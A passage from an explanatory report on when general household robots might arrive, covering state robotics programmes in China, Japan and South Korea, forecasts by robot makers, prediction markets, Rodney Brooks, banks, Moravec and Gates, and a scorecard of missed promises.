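Defence is another motive. The American DARPA contest was military research, and in China the offices that support robot companies overlap with the offices that manage the defence industry. Sun and Nye found that the head of the Beijing bureau that distributes robotics subsidies also runs the city's defence industry office. They conclude that every company in the system is within the defence establishment's reach.

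Sun and Nye have weaker evidence that the military already uses these companies' humanoids. For example, a university with close military ties bought humanoid parts for 209,000 yuan ($30,000), which Sun and Nye consider too advanced for ordinary teaching. But that sum would barely buy one robot, and a university laboratory could easily want such parts for civilian research.

No government appears to publish how much of its humanoid spending goes to household robots. The closest Chinese programme is a set of trials for elder-care robots that two ministries announced in June 2025. A company that runs its trial in homes must place at least 200 robots in 200 households for at least six months. That would be a much longer test than Figure's in 30 homes, and the results could be very informative if the ministries publish failures as well as successes. But the trials are also open to simpler machines,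 such as walking aids and talking companions.

Public spending on industrial humanoids can still help households indirectly. Cheaper motors and better batteries and touch sensors will be useful in any robot, though skills that robots learn in warehouses will help much less in homes.

### Two earlier attempts to put robots in homes

Governments have tried to produce household robots before. In 1998 Japan's trade ministry began the Humanoid Robotics Project, which aimed to develop general domestic helpers. The researchers started with three P3 humanoids bought from Honda. Each weighed 130 kg and ran for about 25 minutes on a charge.

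The project made progress on robot bodies. Its HRP-2, from 2002, weighed only 58 kg and could get up from lying flat on the floor, which Honda's better-known ASIMO could not. The HRP-4, a 2010 robot in the same series, weighed 39 kg. It cost 26 million yen, roughly $300,000 at the time, and its likely customers were research laboratories.

The project did not produce a domestic helper. The engineers had built lighter robots with better balance, but nobody then knew how to teach a robot to handle thousands of different household objects. Kawada, which built the HRP robots, later made its most practical humanoid, Nextage, a factory robot with a torso and two arms on a fixed base instead of legs.

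South Korea took almost the opposite approach. In the mid-2000s its information ministry wanted a robot in every household by about 2020, for close to the price of a personal computer. To keep the robots cheap, engineers moved most of the computing to remote servers, which the robots reached over the country's fast broadband network. The ministry tested them in several hundred homes. The robots could patrol a house, read out the news, teach children English and, in some cases, vacuum the floor.

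The engineers were right that a robot could get computing power over a network, and several of today's developers rely on the same idea. But most of the robots had no useful arms, so they couldn't do housework such as cleaning a kitchen, and smartphones soon offered the news and the English lessons for less money. By 2020 many South Korean homes had a robot vacuum cleaner, but hardly any had a general household robot.

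Robots were far more successful in South Korean factories. By 2023 the country had about one industrial robot for every ten manufacturing workers, the highest ratio in the world. Companies kept buying robots without a national campaign because the machines could already do repetitive factory jobs.

Neither of the earlier programmes had robots that could learn chores from recordings, so their failure is only limited evidence against today's programmes. They do show what public money can speed up, since Japan got the lighter body it paid for and South Korea got its networked robot. Today's programmes again set their firmest targets for bodies, production and deployment, while the data centres are the main public investment in the skill that both earlier projects lacked.

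## When do forecasters expect it, and how have earlier forecasts fared?

Most forecasts put the arrival of a general household robot between 2030 and 2040. The earliest dates come mainly from people who build or finance such robots, and their companies have already missed several deadlines. Earlier forecasters were often right about computers and simple cleaning machines, but they expected robots that do varied chores much too soon.

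### The robot makers' dates

According to StartupCafe's *Șeful companiei chineze Xpeng*, Xpeng's co-president, Brian Gu, told CNBC in November 2026 that the company could start thinking about homes one or two years after its Iron robots succeed in commercial settings. Exame's *Robô humanoide da Xpeng* (2026) gives the same account. Xpeng has therefore promised less than many headlines suggest. For example, TechCentral.ie's *Chinese carmaker Xpeng to begin mass production of humanoid robot in 2027* reports that the company expects the robots in homes within one to two years.

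Xpeng plans to start delivering robots in the second half of 2027. Even if those robots succeed immediately, the company would start considering homes only between late 2028 and late 2029, and a household product would come later. BGR's *Xpeng's New Iron Humanoid Robot Isn't A Toy* (2026) reports that Xpeng is on its ninth generation of robots and has yet to sell one.

Elon Musk said in January 2026 that Tesla would probably be selling Optimus to the public by the end of 2027. He now gives about the same date for the first deliveries to other companies.

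1X's Bernt Børnich expected NEO to do most tasks by itself by late 2026. Around New Year 2026, Figure's Brett Adcock predicted that humanoids would work unsupervised for days in unfamiliar homes that year. Figure's own trials in September fell well short of that, since each run lasted minutes and 44% failed.

Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that his median estimate for when a robot could run a household by itself was about five years, or 2030. This means he sees about an even chance that it will take longer. His forecast is more useful than company launch dates, which seldom come with a probability.

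### Forecasting sites

On Manifold, a site where people bet play money, the market *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* covers the years before 2030. Its rules are unusually strict:

- The robot must do at least five kinds of chore, from a list that includes laundry, dishes, cooking and pet care, in a variety of homes.
- It may take up to five times as long as a person.
- It may need a person to put things right in no more than 5% of attempts.
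- Independent reviews or case studies must confirm all this in real homes.

A robot that passed would nearly meet the conditions of breadth, unseen homes and independence. But the rules set no maximum price, and bettors disagree about whether the robot has to be on sale.

The market's probability fell from 67% in January 2025 to 49% in December, although robots improved a good deal during the year. Figure would have to halve its 44% failure rate about once a year to reach 5% by the end of 2029, which is faster than Tesla's driving software has improved. The market's chores are also harder than Figure's, because "laundry" in the market includes everything from sorting the clothes to putting them away.

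Forecasters on Metaculus, who compete for points, were more cautious than those on Manifold. Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024) also lists a forecast for a "reliable and general household robot". In late 2025 its 53 forecasters had a median of August 2032, with a 25% chance of a date before April 2029 and a 25% chance of one after June 2038. That implies roughly a 30% chance before 2030, compared with 49% on Manifold, although the two sites may define the robot differently.

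The same page gives July 2041 as the median date for a robot on sale that can safely change a baby's nappy unassisted, based on only 18 people's forecasts. Changing a nappy is an everyday task for an ordinary adult, so if the nine-year gap is right, a robot could be reliable at laundry and dishes long before it had human-like intelligence.

In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 74% chance, up from 42% in October 2025, that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video would be commercially available for under $20,000 before 2030. 1X's NEO costs $20,000, so a one-dollar discount would meet the price limit. The hard part would be convincing the judges that the robot is general-purpose and learns from video. The high probability is therefore better evidence that forecasters expect cheap robots than that they expect dependable ones.

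Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) forecasts that 3.47 million will be sold for domestic tasks before 2031. If companies sold 10,000 in 2027, equal to 1X's first-year reservations, sales would have to grow almost sevenfold in each of the next three years to reach that total. The forecast looks much too high, and only 23 people contributed to it.

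### Rodney Brooks's dates

The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since. His July 2026 update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, repeats three of them about a robot that can get around almost any American home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps. He expected a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. The robot would not have to do any chores.

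Brooks now thinks both product dates may be too optimistic, because he has seen no convincing demonstration. He complains that the "homes" in humanoid videos are film sets with wide, clear walkways. Two months later Figure published results from trials in 30 rented homes, partly addressing this complaint. But Figure scored how its robots handled toys, towels and beds, and did not test whether they could climb stairs or get through a cluttered hall.

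He also expects dexterous robot hands to be generally available between 2030 and 2040. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* he adds that robots in use will remain far less dexterous than human hands beyond 2036.

Brooks's record is good, but it makes his forecasting look better than it is. A "no earlier than" prediction fails only if something happens too soon, so anyone who chooses late dates will seldom be wrong. His predictions that something would happen by a certain date are a harder test. He expected some major city to ban human drivers from a large area by 2031, and he now says that prediction is in grave danger of being wrong. He also scores his own predictions, although he publishes the original wording so that readers can check.

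### Market forecasts

Banks forecast very large sales of humanoids, but mostly in the distant future and mostly outside the home. Morgan Stanley expects about a billion humanoids and a $5 trillion market by 2050, according to R&D World, a trade magazine. In its 2025 summary, *Humanoids: A $5 Trillion Market*, the bank expects only about 80 million of them to be in homes. Brooks writes that a company he founded, evidently iRobot, has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes, over about 24 years. Morgan Stanley therefore expects humanoids to spread somewhat faster than robot vacuums did, at a far higher price.

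In February 2024, Goldman Sachs raised its forecast for the humanoid market in 2035 from $6 billion to $38 billion. Macquarie, in *Are we turning a corner on the humanoid robot age*, expects humanoids to start entering homes between the late 2030s and the 2050s. It expects them in factories well before then, because floors, stairs, children and pets make homes harder to work in.

Bank of America predicts that more people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060, mainly because of ageing populations (Lichtenberg, 2026, *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060*). Ageing creates demand for such robots but does not solve the problem of building one that works. The prediction could still come true if a good household humanoid arrived as late as 2045, so it is almost no help in judging claims about the next five years.

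Shorter-term forecasts are easier to check. TechCentral.ie reports that Morgan Stanley expected China to export 50,000 humanoids in 2026. On a generous reading of the figures, all the world's makers shipped about 19,000 in the first half of the year. Either the forecast was far too high or the report misstates it.

The table lists the main household forecasts, roughly from the earliest date to the latest.

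| Forecaster | Made | Event | Date and any stated probability | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Børnich, 1X | 2025 | NEO does most tasks by itself | Late 2026 | Sells the robot |
| Adcock, Figure | New Year 2026 | Humanoids work for days unsupervised in unseen homes | 2026 | Develops the robot |
| Musk, Tesla | January 2026 | Optimus on sale to the public | End of 2027, "probably" | Develops the robot |
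| Gu, Xpeng | November 2026 | Xpeng starts considering homes | Late 2028 at the earliest, if shops succeed | Develops the robot |
| Metaculus | October 2025 | "Tesla Bots" available to US consumers | May 2029 (median) | Points |
| Manifold | December 2025 | Reliable, general household robot | 49% before 2030 | Play money |
| Levine | September 2025 | Robot runs a household by itself | 2030 (median) | Co-founded Physical Intelligence |
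| Metaculus | Late 2025 | Reliable, general household robot | August 2032 (median) | Points |
| Brooks | January 2018 | Affordable robot that can get around almost any US home | No earlier than 2035 | Runs a warehouse-robot company |
| Macquarie | By May 2024 | Humanoids start entering homes | Late 2030s to 2050s | Financial firm |
| Metaculus | Late 2025 | Robot on sale that changes nappies | July 2041 (median) | Points |
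| Morgan Stanley | 2025 | 80 million humanoids in homes | 2050 | Investment bank |
| Bank of America | March 2026 | More people own a humanoid than a car | 2060 | Investment bank |

### Why forecasts of general AI do not answer the question

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) get far more attention than forecasts of household robots, but most definitions of AGI require little or no physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveyed experts in April and May 2026, defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (a person with an excellent forecasting record) expects it in 2047.

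That definition leaves out mainly physical work such as cleaning, cooking and caring, so an AI could meet it without being able to pick up a cup. A household robot could also arrive decades before AGI in this sense, because it wouldn't have to outperform most lawyers at legal work to do chores such as changing a bed.

Metaculus has two well-known questions about general AI. *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, an older copy of the weaker question, sets four tests, none of them physical. The stricter question requires a robot to assemble a model car, according to the copy on the website Longterm Wiki.

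| | Weaker question | Stricter question |
|---|---|---|
| Median on 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |
| Conversation | A Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person | An adversarial Turing test, with questions designed to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Language puzzles and school-leavers' mathematics | Exam questions in many subjects and programming problems |
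| Learning | Explore all 24 rooms of a video game after less than 100 hours of play | No separate test |
| Physical work | None | Assemble a 1:8 scale model Ferrari, or something equivalent, from instructions |

The medians are about four years apart, but the model car accounts for only part of the gap because the conversation and knowledge tests are harder too. Assembling the car would show considerable dexterity, but a single demonstration is enough, and a pair of arms bolted to a workbench could do it. The robot would not have to work in an unfamiliar home, repeat the job reliably or be priced so that consumers could afford it. Even the median for the stricter test is therefore a poor estimate of when a household robot will arrive.

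### Moravec's four generations

Hans Moravec, the computer scientist behind Moravec's paradox, based his forecasts on computing power. Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008) sets out his calculation. The retina detects edges and motion about 10 million times a second, and a computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions a second. The whole brain is 75,000 times heavier than the part of the retina that does this processing. Multiplying a billion by 75,000 gives 75 trillion, which he rounded up to about 100 trillion instructions a second for a human brain.

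He expected four generations of "universal robots" as computers approached that speed:

1. Robots with minds like a lizard's would do almost any simple chore that someone had programmed. He thought these might arrive by 2010.
2. Robots with minds like a mouse's would learn from rewards and penalties.
3. Robots with minds like a monkey's would rehearse tasks in simulation.
4. Robots with human-like minds would reason and generalise. He expected these by 2040.

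Moravec was right about the hardware. Xpeng says Iron's three chips can perform 2,250 trillion operations a second, according to Business Today's *Forget car factories*. That is more than 20 times his figure for the brain, although these operations are simpler than the instructions he counted. He also foresaw robot vacuums that map a home and empty themselves, which are now common. Developers also train robots with rewards and in simulation, as he predicted.

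Moravec's date for general chores was at least 16 years too early. He also expected reasoning to come last, but AI systems learned to reason about mathematics before robots could reliably take out the rubbish. He did allow for this kind of failure, writing that if computing power was not enough, robots with plenty of it would still lack some animal or human skills. So far, handling objects is one of those skills. His date of 2040 could still prove right, but computing power alone is no longer a good reason to believe it.

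### Gates's robot in every home

Bill Gates, then chairman of Microsoft, compared robotics with the personal computer business of the mid-1970s in "A Robot in Every Home" (Scientific American, January 2007). Despite the title, he gave no date, and he wrote that nobody could be certain when or whether the industry would take off. He had a commercial interest, because Microsoft had just released software for programming robots. The company closed its robotics group in 2014.

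Gates was right that successful household robots would be specialised and look little like people. He also repeated a Japan Robot Association forecast that the personal robot market would be worth more than $50 billion a year by 2025, up from about $5 billion. Rivière and Denain put the combined market for robot cleaners and lawn mowers at $10 billion in early 2026. The association may have counted other products, such as toys, but the market still looks far smaller than it forecast. Gates set no deadline for his comparison of robots with computers, so it cannot be settled yet.

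### Promises for 2024 to 2026

The more recent forecasts are a better test because the forecasters already knew about learned controllers. On the podcast *All-In* in April 2024, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya expected a domestic robot within two or three years for about $1,000 a month, according to the website All-In Predictions (2025), while fellow investor David Sacks expected it to take more than five. Stylus' *Humanoid Tech Enters the Home* reports that Weave Robotics, an American startup, planned to ship a laundry-folding and tidying robot in late 2025.

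Sceptics have also made mistakes. The annual *State of AI Report* predicted in 2024 that investment in humanoids would trail off because companies would struggle to find customers. *Why we were wrong about humanoids*, also from State of AI, explains that the forecast underestimated how long investors would fund development before they saw commercial evidence. The error about investment does not show that the report was wrong about customers.

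| Forecast | Position in December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2024: Tesla might sell Optimus outside the company by the end of 2025 | First outside deliveries planned for around the end of 2027 | About two years late, if Tesla meets the new date |
| 1X, March 2025: NEO in at least a few hundred homes by the end of 2025 | In April 2026, robots were going to 1X's laboratory and employees' homes | Apparently missed |
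| 1X, October 2025: first customers receive NEO in 2026 | No clear public record of a delivery | Almost due |
| Weave, 2025: robot for laundry and tidying ships in late 2025 | In early 2026 Weave offered a stationary laundry folder | Slightly late and much narrower |
| Xpeng, September 2026: mass production by the end of the year | Moved to January 2027 | Slightly late |
| Palihapitiya, April 2024: domestic robot by 2026–2027 | NEO costs half his price, but is unproven at dishes and laundry | Right on price; ability still open |
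| Sacks, April 2024: more than five years | No general household robot on sale | Open until April 2029 |
| State of AI, 2024: humanoid investment will trail off | Investors put in far more money | Wrong |

The companies have done better on prices and prototypes than on delivery dates and autonomy. Tesla's target date has slipped by about as much time as has passed. In April 2024 Musk's target for outside sales was 20 months away, and in January 2026 his target for sales to the public was 23 months away.

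Most of the other delays look short partly because the promises are recent. A robot due at the end of 2025 can be at most a year late in December 2026, just as Moravec's robot was only a year late in 2011.

### Does the old record count against learned controllers?

The oldest failures, including Japan's state-funded humanoids, are weak evidence against today's robots, because engineers at the time had to program each skill. Developers can now train a general model and adapt it. Rivière and Denain describe a Toyota Research Institute study that compared such a model with models trained for single tasks, in 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones. The general model performed as well as the single-task models or better on nearly all the tasks.

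That removes one reason for past delays, but a robot that has learned a chore still has to do it dependably. Moravec describes customers who rejected industrial robots that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs. He concluded that a robot had to run for at least six months before it needed an expert's attention. To meet that standard, a household robot that did five chores a day would have to complete about 900 without a service call. The early industrial robots had the skill to do their jobs, so their failures are still relevant even if robots now learn better.

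Brooks argues in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026) that people confuse the speed of research with the speed of adoption. A laboratory breakthrough may lead to major improvements every six months, but in his account even software usually takes 20 years or more to spread widely, and hardware takes longer. When a reader suggested that these cycles were getting shorter, he replied that everyone in his earlier examples had also thought their time was different.

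Brooks's reply is too sweeping. The Pew Research Center found in 2013, six years after the first iPhone, that 56% of American adults had a smartphone. A useful robot could also spread quickly, although most smartphone buyers already paid for a mobile phone and few families have a budget for a $20,000 machine. Brooks's argument therefore applies more to when household robots will be common than to when the first good one will go on sale.

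Tesla's revised date gives a rough idea of how far to push back a developer's forecast. If the first outside deliveries come at the end of 2027, they will have taken 44 months instead of 20, or 2.2 times as long as Musk suggested. The same factor would move Levine's median from 2030 to about 2036. It applies less well to Metaculus's August 2032 forecast, because forecasters there can already allow for how often robot makers are late.
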